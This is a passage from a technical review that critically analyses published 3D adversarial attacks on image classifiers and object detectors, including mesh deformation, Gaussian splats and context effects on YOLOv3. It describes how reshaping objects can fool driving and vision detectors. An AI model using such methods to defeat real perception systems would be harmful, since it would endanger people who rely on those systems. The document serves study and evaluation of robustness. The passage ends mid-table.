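The amplitude a is the same for all discs. The weight ωᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much disc i contributes to the deformation and is zero in protected areas. No disc's centre moves more than 10 centimetres. Some steps in the simulated measurement and in the detection have no usable gradient, so Cui and colleagues pick the best deformation from a list prepared in advance.

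This permits only a swelling or a dent of a preset form, which rules out sideways movement and any ripples not on the list. The result is easy to describe and probably easier to manufacture than thousands of separate displacements. But 10 centimetres is a large change on a traffic cone, so the goal here is different from making a change that people don't notice.

Describing a shape with fewer parameters limits the search for an adversarial one. Liu and colleagues found the same with light. Adversarial lights still existed but were harder to find when they described the light with three parameters of a natural sky instead of 49 coefficients per colour.

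The evidence on shape is mixed. Cui and colleagues compared their preset deformation with their own version of MSF-ADV, an earlier attack that optimises a full mesh. With colour unchanged, the full mesh pushed the detector DeepInteraction below the detection threshold in 73% of placements, compared with 34% for the preset deformation. On the detector BEVFusion, the rates were 3% for the full mesh and 60% for the preset deformation. The comparison can't isolate the effect of having fewer parameters, because the two methods also differ in how they represent the cone and how they search, and both detectors use laser measurements as well as cameras.

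### Neural scene representations

A neural radiance field represents an object with a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. The surface lies where the density rises sharply. Faster versions store feature vectors in a 3D grid and use the network only to decode them. TT3D uses one grid for shape and another for colour, and builds both from a few photographs, so the attacker doesn't need a finished 3D model.

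Huang and colleagues optimise the colours through the grid and its network, but they extract a mesh once at the start and move its vertices directly. Changing the shape grid instead could make the surface grow, split or open up, which moving the vertices of a fixed mesh cannot do. However, tuning the shape that way deformed the object strongly, and comparing it with the original would have meant extracting a new mesh repeatedly during the attack, which takes too long.

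TT3D limits both the size and the roughness of shape changes. The Chamfer distance compares each vertex with the nearest vertex of the other mesh, so shifting the whole object now incurs a penalty. A Laplacian term and an edge-length term keep the surface smooth. These two terms depend only on the altered mesh, whereas *MeshAdv* penalises only the change, so TT3D's terms can also smooth sharp features of the original object.

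Under these limits, Huang and colleagues found that changing the shape alone hardly ever produced an arbitrarily chosen label, and they left shape-only attacks out of their table. Such attacks nearly always succeeded in *MeshAdv*, but there they had to work for only one known camera, while TT3D needs one object that works from random viewpoints. TT3D's objects also have natural colours and markings, which may help the network recognise them even when the shading changes. Adding shape changes to texture changes made little difference to the success rate against the network used for the optimisation. The rate fell from 91.6% to 89.0% for ResNet-101 and rose from 94.3% to 96.7% for DenseNet-121.

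*Adv3D* (2023) also uses radiance fields, but it keeps the ordinary shapes of vehicles and makes only their texture adversarial.

### Gaussian splats

Since 2025, several attacks have used Gaussian splats, which represent an object as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. In *3DGAA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack camera-based detectors for driving by optimising all 14 numbers that describe each blob, so that shape and appearance change together. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) alter the blobs directly to mislead the detector Faster R-CNN, without needing the photographs used to build the scene.

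Splats rule out the fewest shapes of all these representations. Blobs can float, turn transparent or leave holes, and nothing forces them to form a closed, printable surface. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) criticises an earlier attack, MPAM-3DGS, which changes the same kinds of attributes, for often leaving jagged edges and misaligned parts. *ComplicitSplat* proposes a competing method, which uses colours visible only from certain angles, but the flaws it describes are to be expected when no penalty holds neighbouring blobs together.

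Splats also change how a shape attack works. In *AdvMTO*, the splats are discs whose colours come from photographs and so already include the lighting. The renderer adds no new shading, and each disc keeps its orientation when it moves. Moving the discs changes the outline, the overlaps and the distances a laser would measure, but it does not change the shading, whereas *MeshAdv* can make a face lighter or darker by tilting it.

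If an attack changes colour and opacity as well as position, its success can't be attributed to shape. Cui and colleagues therefore also test deformed objects with their original colours. They use flat discs instead of blobs because a disc has a clear normal to move along.

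## What was measured on DenseNet and Inception-v3

In their classifier tests, Xiao and colleagues attacked shape and surface colour separately, using models in one plain colour. They reasoned that people easily recognise a plain grey aeroplane or bicycle by its form, so an attack on such a model is an attack on shape. They also had a practical motive, since a slight dent in a plain surface may be harder to notice than a pattern painted on it. Both kinds of attack produced the chosen wrong label almost every time.

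### The 504 renderings

The 3D models come from PASCAL3D+, a research collection that includes models of everyday objects. Xiao and colleagues used seven classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. For each class they fixed 72 combinations of camera and light, which gives 504 renderings. They then ran six separate attacks on each rendering, trying to get it classified as each of the other six classes in turn.

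There were 3,024 shape attacks on each network, 72 for each of the 42 pairs of true class and target class. Each attack produced its own altered mesh. At 5,000 iterations per attack, the shape tests on the two networks took about 30 million rounds of rendering and computing gradients.

The 504 renderings differ in camera and light, but the paper does not say how many different models each class has, so they may show as few as seven objects. A success rate over 72 renderings of one chair is good evidence about that chair but weaker evidence about chairs in general.

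The camera could be anywhere around the object and at any elevation from level to straight overhead, with all angles equally likely, so a third of the random draws looked down at more than 60 degrees. From straight above, an upright bottle looks like a disc and a bicycle like little more than a line. Xiao and colleagues kept only renderings that both networks named correctly, so they probably discarded many of these steep views. The 100% accuracy they report for the unaltered models results from this selection and does not measure how well DenseNet and Inception-v3 recognise plain grey models.

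The number of discarded renderings would have helped to measure that, but Xiao and colleagues report neither that number nor the networks' confidence in the correct labels. If the networks misclassified most of the original renderings, they may have classified many of the remaining ones correctly by only a narrow margin, and then any small change could change the label. Narrow margins mainly help an untargeted attack, though. If "boat" scores barely higher than "canoe", a slight disturbance may put "canoe" on top, but it usually won't put "sofa" there. The selection is therefore unlikely to explain why the targeted attacks succeeded.

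How easily an attack succeeds also depends on which ImageNet categories count as the target class. ImageNet's categories are narrower than the seven classes. In one of the paper's figures, for example, the network labels the aeroplane "airliner". If several ImageNet categories count as "chair", the attacker has several ways to succeed. Xiao and colleagues do not list the categories they matched to each class.

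### Success rates and roughness

They report the results for three cases, a scheme similar to the one that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 for attacks on pixels. The "best case" covers only the target class that is easiest to reach, the "average case" covers all six targets, and the "worst case" covers only the hardest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. The results for shape were:

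| Target class | DenseNet: success | DenseNet: Laplacian loss | Inception-v3: success | Inception-v3: Laplacian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100% | 0.000084 | 100% | 0.000048 |
| All six | 100% | 0.00018 | 99.8% | 0.00012 |
| Hardest | 100% | 0.00030 | 98.6% | 0.00023 |

DenseNet gave the attacker's label in all 3,024 attacks. The rates for Inception-v3 correspond to about seven failures. If the hardest case covers 504 attacks, one for each rendering, its 98.6% success rate means seven failed, and seven failures in 3,024 attacks give the 99.8% in the row above.

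The Laplacian loss measures roughness rather than distance, and it exaggerates differences because it sums squares. For DenseNet, the hardest target has 3.6 times the loss of the easiest, but if the pattern of movement were the same, the vertices would only have to move 1.9 times as far. For Inception-v3, the loss ratio is 4.8 and the distance ratio would be 2.2.

Some of that gap may be due to chance. The paper's wording suggests that the researchers picked one easiest and one hardest target for each true class. If they instead picked them separately for each picture, a gap would appear even if all six targets were equally hard on average, because the largest of six varying numbers exceeds the smallest. A breakdown by pairs of classes would settle this, but the paper doesn't give one for these attacks.

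Under the earlier assumptions about the mesh and the loss, faces typically tilt by about 0.1 degrees for the easiest target on Inception-v3 and 0.25 degrees for the hardest on DenseNet. These tilts change the brightness of a face at 45 degrees to the lamp by at most about 0.2 and 0.5 grey levels, respectively.

An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so rounding would remove much of a change this small. During the attack, the renderer passes unrounded values to the network because gradients cannot flow through rounding. If the success rates also come from unrounded images, saving the images as ordinary files and reloading them might lower those rates. Xiao and colleagues do not report such a test. It would take little effort and would show whether the attack depends on differences too small for an ordinary image file to store.

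Nearly every attack succeeded, so the success rates are of little use for judging which network is harder to fool. All of the failures were on Inception-v3, which suggests that it is slightly more robust, but the changes that fooled it were smoother than those that fooled DenseNet in all three cases. On average, the smoothness loss was 1.5 times as high for DenseNet, which is equivalent to making the same pattern of displacements about 22% larger. The failures may also be due more to the search than to the network, since five rounds of adjusting the smoothness weight λ could occasionally end on a poor value.

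Because the search sets no limit on roughness, a graph of the success rate at each level of roughness would be more informative than a single rate. For instance, if 90% of the attacks on DenseNet succeeded below a loss of 0.0001 and only 50% of those on Inception-v3 did, DenseNet would be the easier target. The averages in the table don't show whether attacks on a network always require about the same roughness, or usually require very little and occasionally a great deal.

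### Random displacements as a control

*MeshAdv* contains no test with random damage, so it does not directly rule out the possibility that these networks might mislabel almost any slightly damaged model. Both learned from photographs, and a plain grey rendering with a rough surface looks unlike most of their training images.

Liu and colleagues did run such a control, on a ResNet-101 classifier trained on ImageNet. They used 10,000 adversarial shapes and capped both adversarial and random displacements at 0.002. The adversarial shapes fooled the classifier more often. The random shapes apparently fooled it 17.5% of the time, going by the label in their chart.

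If so, about one random shape in six changed the classifier's answer. That is a substantial error rate for unoptimised changes, and it makes an untargeted success rate on rendered objects hard to interpret without a random control. For example, if an attack succeeded 30% of the time, random changes could account for more than half of its successes.

The targeted attacks in *MeshAdv* are much less exposed to this problem. A classifier gives each picture one top label, so a randomly altered bottle can match at most one of the six targets. If random changes cause an error 17.5% of the time and every error lands on one of the six targets, the average targeted success rate is 17.5/6, or 2.9%. In practice it would be lower, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and most errors would land elsewhere. *MeshAdv*'s targeted success rate against DenseNet was 100%. The 17.5% comes from a different network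 and different objects, but even if random changes fooled DenseNet every time, their average targeted success rate would be at most 17%.

The random changes in Liu's control were also probably much rougher than the adversarial changes in *MeshAdv*. On the mesh used in the earlier comparison, random movements of 0.002 would have to be about 52 times smaller, or 0.00004, for their Laplacian loss to match DenseNet's average. That is a fiftieth of a millimetre on an object one metre long, and random changes that small would probably alter very few labels.

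In a simple matched control for *MeshAdv*, an experimenter could move the vertices at random, scale the movement until its Laplacian loss equals that of the adversarial mesh, render the result with the same camera and light, and count the wrong labels. It would be worth testing both smooth random bulges and fine roughness, because the two produce very different shading at the same loss. If both kinds of random change rarely altered the label, that would show that the attack's success depends on the direction in which each vertex moves.

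### What people recognised

An altered mesh counts as an adversarial example only if people still recognize the original object. If the mesh really looked like a bicycle, a classifier would be right to label it "bicycle". Xiao and colleagues tested whether people still recognized the original objects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They took adversarial images that had fooled the classifiers and showed each one for two seconds. Participants then had unlimited time to choose between the true class and the attacker's target, which appeared in random order.

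People chose the true class in 99.29% of 3,820 judgements and the attacker's label in the other 27 or so. The classifiers had misclassified all of these pictures. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so the participants did recognise the objects. The result also supports the reasoning behind the plain grey models, because people could identify them without any markings.

Xiao and colleagues report 3,820 judgements from 49 people, an average of 78 each, but they also state that no participant could do more than 50 trials, which would allow at most 2,450 judgements. Perhaps the limit applied to each batch of work and not to each person, or one of the numbers is wrong. The total does fit the statement that five people saw each picture, which gives 764 pictures. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the pictures, or how many had altered shapes and how many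 had altered colours. It also gives a margin of ±1.96 percentage points without defining it. This is probably the spread between participants, since the sampling error for 3,820 independent judgements would be only about 0.14 points.

None of this casts much doubt on the main result, since even 2,450 judgements would be enough to show that people recognise the objects. The larger problem is that Xiao and colleagues claim the study shows the changes to be "negligible to human perception", but the participants never had to look for a change. Someone choosing between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" would pick "aeroplane" even if the fuselage were visibly crumpled. Participants would score nearly the same whether a change was invisible or ugly, as long as the object stayed recognisable.

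A researcher could test whether people notice the change by showing them the original and altered renderings side by side and asking which one was altered. If people were right only half the time, the change would be invisible under those conditions. The study also had no unaltered pictures for comparison, so the 27 wrong answers could come from the attack, from inattention, or from pairs such as chair and sofa that people might confuse anyway.

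The paper's grids of originals and altered versions for both networks give some separate evidence that the changes are slight. The researchers state that they picked the samples for the Inception-v3 grids at random. But the grids and the study both use rendered pictures, with the light within 60 degrees of the viewing direction. A person who could turn the model around, or shine a lamp across its surface at a low angle, would have a better chance of finding the dents.

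### How far "consistently" holds

The attack failed about seven times, which contradicts the claim by Xiao and colleagues that they can "always fool" leading networks. The phrase "almost 100%", used elsewhere in the paper, is more accurate. They also use the word "consistently", which is fair for the classifier results if it describes the attack method rather than any particular mesh.

The experiment supports the claim that for nearly every tested camera P, light L and target label y′, some altered mesh S′ gives g(R(S′; P, L)) = y′, though the mesh may differ each time. The 3,024 attacks on each network did not test the much stronger claim that a single mesh produces y′ for every P and L, because each mesh had to work in only one picture. When Xiao and colleagues tried camera angles that they had not used in the optimisation, success rates fell well below 100%.

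Liu and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on the camera by altering a model of a jaguar so that the classifier labelled it a cat from one known viewpoint and a dog from another. They only had to specify a different target label for each view and add the two losses. The wrong label therefore depends on both shape and viewpoint, and one altered shape can produce several wrong labels.

The plain colour of the 3D models may also have made the attacks easier. On a real aircraft, windows and lettering would still be evidence for the correct label after an attacker changed the shading. This may be one reason why Huang and colleagues could almost never produce a chosen label with shape changes alone. Their objects had natural colours, but their attacks also had to work from random viewpoints. Attacking the same 3D models with and without realistic colours, under one fixed camera, would separate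 the two explanations.

These tests also favored the attacker, who had gradients through both the network and the renderer. The same renderer produced the images for the attack and the test, so a quirk of that program could have contributed to the attack's success. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection against Liu's group, whose renderer was custom-built, and point out that their own is publicly available. A public renderer makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it can also have quirks that affect the result.

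The two studies together are more convincing on this point than either alone. Liu and colleagues also found adversarial shapes, using a different renderer, a different network and other objects, which they placed in front of background images. In one example, the classifier initially labelled the image "banana" with 99% confidence. After the attack, it labelled the image "slug" with 91% confidence, and its confidence in "banana" fell to 1%. They had chosen the camera and background for such examples by hand so that the classifier started with the correct label.

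Xiao and colleagues object that the target labels in Liu's work seem close to the true ones, citing jaguar and elephant. The objection applies reasonably well to banana and slug, which are both long, soft-edged and curved. The 42 pairs in *MeshAdv* also include some similar classes, such as chair and sofa. But they include aeroplane and bottle too, for which DenseNet gave the attacker's label in all 72 attempts in each direction.

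## What was shown on YOLOv3 and other detectors

Xiao and colleagues ran thousands of attacks on classifiers, but for the detector YOLOv3 they show only a few pictures. These pictures show that reshaping one object can make YOLOv3 miss another, which the classifier tests could not show. When the attacker reshapes a bunny standing on a desk, YOLOv3 no longer detects the desk.

### A room and a photograph

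The indoor scene is entirely synthetic. Xiao and colleagues arranged a table and a chair by hand, lit them with a single lamp and a little ambient light, and put the Stanford Bunny, a scanned rabbit figurine used as a standard test model in computer graphics, on the table. They managed to hide either the table or every detected object by changing only the bunny's shape, and again by changing only its colour. They describe the changes as "almost unnoticeable".

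To hide everything, the attacker would presumably extend the disappearance loss from one label to all labels, but the paper gives no formula for this.

For the outdoor test, Xiao and colleagues rendered their mesh into a real photograph of a dog and a bicycle. To match the scene's lighting, they estimated the daylight with an existing tool and adapted the result to their renderer. They then reshaped the mesh to hide the dog from the detector and, in a separate attack, the bicycle. Both attacks worked. For each target, they also show a control picture containing the unaltered mesh.

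The dog and the bicycle are part of the photograph, so the attack cannot edit them. Because the renderer draws no shadows or reflected light, reshaping the mesh changes only the mesh's pixels and a few along its outline, where it covers slightly more or less of the background. The same is true for the desk in the synthetic room. YOLOv3 therefore stops detecting an object even though that object's pixels are almost identical to those in the control. A physical bunny's shadow on the desk would also change slightly.

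### How a change on the bunny reaches the table

Each filter in a convolutional network covers only a few pixels, but every further layer widens the area that can influence a result. By the last layers of a deep detector, the scores for one box can depend on the whole picture. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such detectors with R-CNN, an older, slower and less accurate detector that processed each candidate region separately and so could not use an object's surroundings. Surroundings usually help detection, since a blurred shape on a road is probably a vehicle, but they also let an attacker lower an object's score without altering the object.

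Saha and colleagues tested this on YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3. They put a square patch in the corner of each picture, covering less than 6% of the picture, and used only pictures in which the patch did not overlap any object of the category they wanted to hide. Optimising the patch's pattern for each picture reduced the mean average precision across all categories from 76.0 to 55.4. The score was 76.3 with a white square in the same place and 76.2 with random noise.

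They also built a version of YOLOv2 whose later layers had only 1 × 1 filters, which cannot combine information from neighbouring positions. An adversarial patch did not lower this version's score, which was 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. This is good evidence that the attack depends on information spreading across the picture. However, the change made the detector worse on unaltered pictures, since the normal network scored 76.85 on the same ones.

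Of the 20 categories, dining tables were the hardest to hide with a patch in the corner. Their average precision fell only from 76.3 to 71.3, while that of dogs fell from 85.4 to 62.9 and that of bicycles from 81.0 to 71.5. The bunny was better placed than a corner patch to affect the table's score, since it stood on the desk and probably lay partly inside the table's box.

Lee and Kolter (2019) attacked YOLOv3 itself in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They optimised one patch for many pictures and placed it at random positions, where it may sometimes have covered part of an object. The patch reduced the mean average precision from 55.4 to 13.8. A printed copy held in front of a webcam also suppressed detections, but it failed to hide objects that YOLOv3 had detected with high confidence. Distance also mattered, as the printed patch affected distant objects less.

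Pixels that do not show an object can affect the label a detector gives it, whether they are inside or outside the object's bounding box. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) shows this with a single picture, in which YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat were also blacked out, the label became "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

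These studies explain how reshaping a bunny could hide a table, but they do not measure how well reshaping works. A patch can have any colours, and Saha and colleagues set no limit on how visible theirs could be. An attacker who reshapes a plain bunny can change only its shading and outline, and must change them smoothly.

### What a larger test would report

Xiao and colleagues show four successful shape attacks on YOLOv3 in these two scenes, plus one in which a reshaped bunny hides a chair in a scene drawn by a different renderer. They do not state how many scenes they tried or how often the attack failed. The four attacks come from only two scenes, but even if they were a random, independent sample, the true success rate could be as low as about 47% at the 95% confidence level.

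They also give no confidence threshold for reporting an object. Suppose it is 0.5 and the dog scores 0.52 next to the unaltered mesh and 0.48 next to the altered one. The dog disappears from the output although its score has barely changed, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 would look the same in the pictures. They give no Laplacian loss for the altered meshes either, so readers cannot compare the roughness of these changes with the roughness of those that fooled the classifiers.

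The control pictures with unaltered meshes matter because adding any object can disturb a detector. Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted ordinary objects at many positions in 29 pictures and checked whether the detections of the original objects changed. Among the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, 4.5% produced changes under a loose criterion for matching boxes and 22.4% under a very strict one.

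For the dog and the bicycle, the controls rule out that the mesh hid the target just by being there. But they can't show whether a randomly dented mesh would have worked as well, so a larger test should include the same matched random control as the classifier tests.

Here is how the results of such a test might look, with invented numbers for 200 photographs in which the detector initially finds the dog:

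| Object added to the photograph | Dog still detected |
|---|---|
| Unaltered bunny | 190 |
| Randomly dented bunny | 186 |
| Adversarial bunny | 60 |

The adversarial bunny hides 140 dogs, a success rate of 70%. The random dents hide 14, so optimising the shape accounts for a net 126.

The test should also report average precision for the hidden category, ideally at several thresholds. Lee and Kolter show how much the threshold matters. They discarded all boxes below a chosen confidence before computing the score:

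| Confidence threshold | YOLOv3 without patch | YOLOv3 with patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 7.2 |

Average precision alone doesn't show whether an attack hides objects. It also falls when an attack produces many false detections without hiding anything, so Saha and colleagues ignored false detections at the position of their patch. It can also rise when a detector reports fewer objects. When *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) replaced the backgrounds of COCO pictures with a solid colour, YOLO26M's average precision was about 5% higher than on the original pictures, although the detector reported at least 9% fewer objects. A count of missed targets would reveal such losses.

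### A learned outline that hides a person

A later study attacked detectors with shape on a larger set of pictures, though with a very different kind of shape. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, covered part of a person with a flat white patch and optimised only the patch's outline. They describe the outline with a Fourier series, a sum of simple rotations:

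F(t) = Σ cₖ · e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

Here t runs from 0 to 2π as a point travels once around the outline, and i is the square root of −1. The real part of F(t) is the point's horizontal position, and the imaginary part is its vertical position. The attacker adjusts the coefficients cₖ, each made up of two real numbers.

The coefficient c₀ sets the centre of the shape. The term for k = 1 draws a circle, and adding k = −1 turns it into an ellipse. Adding any further term to the circle produces |k − 1| evenly spaced bumps, so k = −2 gives three and k = 10 gives nine. K therefore limits how fine the detail can be. With K = 10, the outline has 21 complex coefficients, or 42 real numbers. Wang and colleagues also penalise outlines in which the higher terms outweigh the basic ellipse, to avoid thin spikes.

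To draw the patch, their program computes each pixel's winding number, which is the number of times the curve goes around that pixel. For a simple curve, this is 1 inside and 0 outside. The exact number jumps at the outline, which causes the same problem for gradients as the edge of a mesh, so the program approximates it with a sum over sampled points on the curve. This sum changes smoothly near the outline, so the attacker can calculate how each coefficient affects the detector's output.

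The attack uses a patch centred on the person to lower YOLOv3's objectness scores for them. A patch with 60% of the height and width of the person's box, for example, covers at most 36% of the box's area. In one example, the optimised patch reduced the detector's confidence to 15.9%, while a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left it between 93.2% and 94.9%.

Wang and colleagues then tested the attack on 140 COCO pictures. It succeeded more often as K increased, and average precision for people fell. With K = 10 it also worked against two other detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. Wang and colleagues plot the success rate against the confidence threshold, which avoids having to choose one threshold, but they do not state the rates in the text.

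They conclude that the effect comes from the outline's geometry and not from "mere occlusion". The comparison with simple shapes shows that the covered area alone doesn't explain it. But the optimised patch may cover more important parts of the person than a rectangle of the same area. Another experiment makes this plausible. They searched for the smallest region of a picture they could cover to make the classifier ResNet-50 give a wrong answer. Covering a great white shark's teeth and dorsal fin, 26% of the picture, changed the label to "hammerhead". Shifting or mirroring the optimised patch on the same person could separate the two explanations. The patch should often still work if its outline misled the detector, but should lose much of its effect if it worked by covering particular body parts.

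Outlines can carry a lot of information for a network. Wang and colleagues drew a single filled shape on a black background and optimised its outline until a classifier gave a chosen label. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories on seven networks, including DenseNet-121 and two transformers. With K above 20, the attack produced the chosen label for more than 96% of categories on most of the networks, and for about 90% on Swin Transformer. For "ice bear", ResNet-50's confidence rose from 1% at K = 5 to 99% at K = 25. Some of the shapes are also recognisable to people, such as a fish for "tench", but the outline for "golden retriever" is more abstract.

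These results make it more plausible that small changes to a mesh's outline contribute to attacks like those in *MeshAdv*, but they are not evidence that such changes are enough on their own. Wang and colleagues design a whole two-dimensional outline from scratch. On the detectors, they use it to cover the target, and anyone would notice a white patch over a third of a person's box. In *MeshAdv*, the attacker has to keep the bunny looking like the same bunny and changes its shading as well as its outline.

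### Newer detectors

It is unclear whether reshaping a mesh would also work against later YOLO versions or transformer-based detectors. In their survey of attacks through differentiable renderers, Hull and colleagues cite *MeshAdv*'s attack on YOLOv3 as their example of a mesh attack on an object detector, and call for tests on newer architectures. The more recent tests differ in other ways. Cui and colleagues attacked two detectors that also use laser scanners, and for one of them chose the deformation with adversarial colours already applied.

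In a study of Gaussian splats, another group led by Hull attacked YOLOv8 with a car that shows a road-like texture only when seen from above. YOLOv8 detected the normal car from 80 of 110 viewpoints but missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views with the road texture. The attack does not rely on the car's shape, and some of the difference may be due to the viewpoint, since detectors may have more trouble with cars seen from above.

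Newer detectors still depend on an object's surroundings. Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects from COCO pictures onto new natural backgrounds and compared five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, by 159% for YOLO26M and by 227% for Faster R-CNN. These increases are relative to each detector's own misses on the original pictures, so they do not show which detector missed the most objects. Replacing a whole background is a much bigger change than denting one object in the scene.

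Among the newer detectors, smaller changes affected YOLOv11 much more than RT-DETR, which is transformer-based. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a detection with the rest of the picture masked. In 62% of cases, some of these pixels lay outside the object's bounding box. Disturbing only the outside pixels, for example by applying blur or noise once, removed 3.3% of YOLOv11's detections but only 0.07% of RT-DETR's. Disturbing the pixels inside the box removed 7.8% and 0.10%, respectively.

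RT-DETR may therefore be harder to attack by reshaping a neighbouring object. But Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not optimise these disturbances, and optimised changes can be much more effective than random ones, as they were for the corner patches on YOLOv2.

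## Whether the effect survives a new viewpoint, light, renderer or network

In the classifier tests on DenseNet and Inception-v3, each altered mesh had to fool the network in only one picture. If the camera moves, or a different program draws the picture, the network receives different pixels and may label the object correctly again. Xiao et al. and Liu et al. each tested this. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 83%, depending on what the researchers changed and what they counted as a success.

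### Several cameras in one loss

To make one shape work from several viewpoints, the attacker renders it from each of them and adds up the losses:

total loss = Σᵢ C(g(R(S′; Pᵢ, L))) + λ × perceptual loss

Here C is the adversarial loss for a single image, and i indexes the training cameras. The gradient for a vertex is the sum of its gradients from all the cameras. Liu and colleagues give this sum for their lighting attacks, but they also altered shapes for several views at once. One example is a mailbox that the classifier mislabels from different angles.

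Views in which the attack has not yet succeeded dominate the sum, because the cross-entropy loss is large when the target label has a low probability and almost zero once the attack has succeeded. Gradients from different views can also conflict. A matte face has the same brightness from every side, so if darkening it raises the "bicycle" score in one view and lowers it in another, the two gradients partly cancel.

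With a fixed list of cameras, the optimiser can fit the shape to exactly those angles. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues draw viewpoints at random during the optimisation and minimise the expected loss. They also vary the object's pose and distance, and the picture's contrast and blur. Athalye and colleagues had earlier used this technique, called Expectation over Transformation, for their turtle and baseball.

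### Unseen viewpoints

Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes for 5, 10 or 15 azimuth angles and tested them from another 20 angles in the same range. They counted only pictures that received the attacker's chosen label:

| Training views | Azimuth 45° to 60° | Azimuth 35° to 70° | Azimuth 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The success rate rises with more training views and falls as the range of angles widens. A wider range seems to lower it even when the training views are about as dense. If the angles were evenly spaced from one end of the range to the other, 5 views over 15° would be 3.8° apart, 10 views over 35° would be 3.9° apart, and 15 views over 60° would be 4.3° apart. An unseen view would be about equally close to a training view in all three cases, yet the success rate falls from 67% to 58% to 48%.

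With 15 training views in the narrowest range, the spacing would be about 1°, so every unseen view would lie within about half a degree of a training view. The attack still failed on 21% of the unseen views. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with transfer, because the attack may also have failed on some training views. Xiao and colleagues do not report its success rate on those.

A small rotation can matter because it slides the shading across the pixel grid. On a round object 200 pixels wide, a 1° rotation moves the middle of the visible surface sideways by about 1.7 pixels and leaves the parts near the rim almost in place. This shifts a faint ripple two pixels wide onto quite different pixels but barely changes how a bulge 20 pixels wide looks. Optimising over many nearby views should therefore favour coarser changes. The paper omits the Laplacian losses of these shapes, which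 would help to test this.

It also omits the network, the objects and the number of shapes behind the table. A single set of 20 pictures cannot give a rate of 67%, so the numbers must be averages over several attacks. The table gives a range only for azimuth, and nothing shows how well the shapes fool the network from a new height or distance.

### Why Liu's rates are so much lower

Liu and colleagues found far less transfer. They sampled 500 views from which the classifier labelled a given shape correctly, then optimised the shape for a few of them. Shapes optimised for one view fooled the classifier in 0.6% of unseen views, and shapes optimised for five views did so in 3.6%. For a single object, that is 3 and 18 views out of 500. They report testing on all 500 views, however, so these counts may include the training views.

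Altered light transferred much better in the same test, at 29.4% after one training view and 64.2% after five. A new light changes the shading all over the object, whereas a shape attack like Liu's changes only the surface visible to a training camera, because hidden faces receive no gradient and no smoothness term moves their vertices along with the visible ones. On a sphere, two cameras 60° apart share two thirds of their visible surface, and two on opposite sides share none. A shape optimised for one front view therefore looks unchanged from behind, and the classifier still labels it correctly.

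Xiao's group and Liu's both used five training views, but Xiao's reached between 28% and 67% and Liu's reached 3.6%, so the number of training views cannot explain the gap. The range of views could explain all of it. Suppose that a shape works only in a small window around each training view. For Xiao's five views over 60°, 28% of the range is about 17°, or 3.4° per training view. For the five views over 35°, the window is 3.2°. If Liu's 500 views were spread evenly around a full circle, 3.6% of the circle would be 13°, or 2.6° for each of the five training views. The 0.6% that Liu's group reached with one training view would be 2.2°. The two studies would then have found nearly the same sensitivity to viewpoint and tested it over very different ranges. Liu and colleagues do not give their range, so a reader can confirm the effect of range only within Xiao's table.

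Readers cannot check the other possible causes:

- **Size of the change.** Liu and colleagues give the cap of 0.002 on each vertex for their comparison with random shapes, but give no cap for the test of viewpoints. Xiao and colleagues set no fixed limit and do not report how rough their multi-view shapes were.
- **Length of the search.** Liu's short searches may have stopped as soon as the label changed. A shape that only just changes the label is easy to undo by moving the camera. Xiao's much longer search keeps raising the confidence in the wrong label.
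- **Network.** Liu's group presumably attacked ResNet-101, as in their other examples, while Xiao's group do not name the network they used here.

Xiao's rates are also for producing a chosen label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. If Liu's test accepted any wrong label, the gap is even larger than it appears from the numbers.

An attack on a 3D object can work from nearly every viewpoint when the attacker may repaint the object freely. As a baseline for TT3D, Huang and colleagues extended the method from *MeshAdv* to change vertices and colours together, with no limit on the colours. From random viewpoints, the resulting objects received the chosen label in 99.9% of pictures on ResNet-101 and 99.1% on DenseNet-121, the networks used in the optimisation. A shape attack on a plain object can change only its shading and outline, which probably makes it harder for the attack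 to work from many viewpoints.

### A different lamp

Neither Xiao's nor Liu's group reports testing altered shapes by changing only the light, but the brightness formula gives some idea of what to expect. In the earlier worked example, a face at 45 degrees to the lamp darkened by 4.5 grey levels when it tilted 2 degrees away. If the lamp moves by 10 degrees, the same tilt darkens the face by 3.7 or 5.2 levels, depending on the direction the lamp moves. If the lamp moves to the mirrored position, the same tilt turns the face towards the lamp and brightens it by 4.3 levels.

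A small error in the lamp's direction should therefore leave most of the pattern intact, while light from the opposite side should reverse it. Purely ambient light would remove the shading pattern and leave only the changes to the outline. These predictions ignore shadows, which would also move.

### Another renderer with the same camera and light

Xiao and colleagues also took the meshes from their main classifier tests and rendered them again in Mitsuba, the photorealistic renderer, with the same camera and light. Mitsuba computes shadows and light that bounces between surfaces, both of which the simple renderer leaves out. They then showed the new pictures to the same classifier that each mesh had originally fooled, and counted any wrong label as a success:

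| Label the attacker had aimed for | DenseNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
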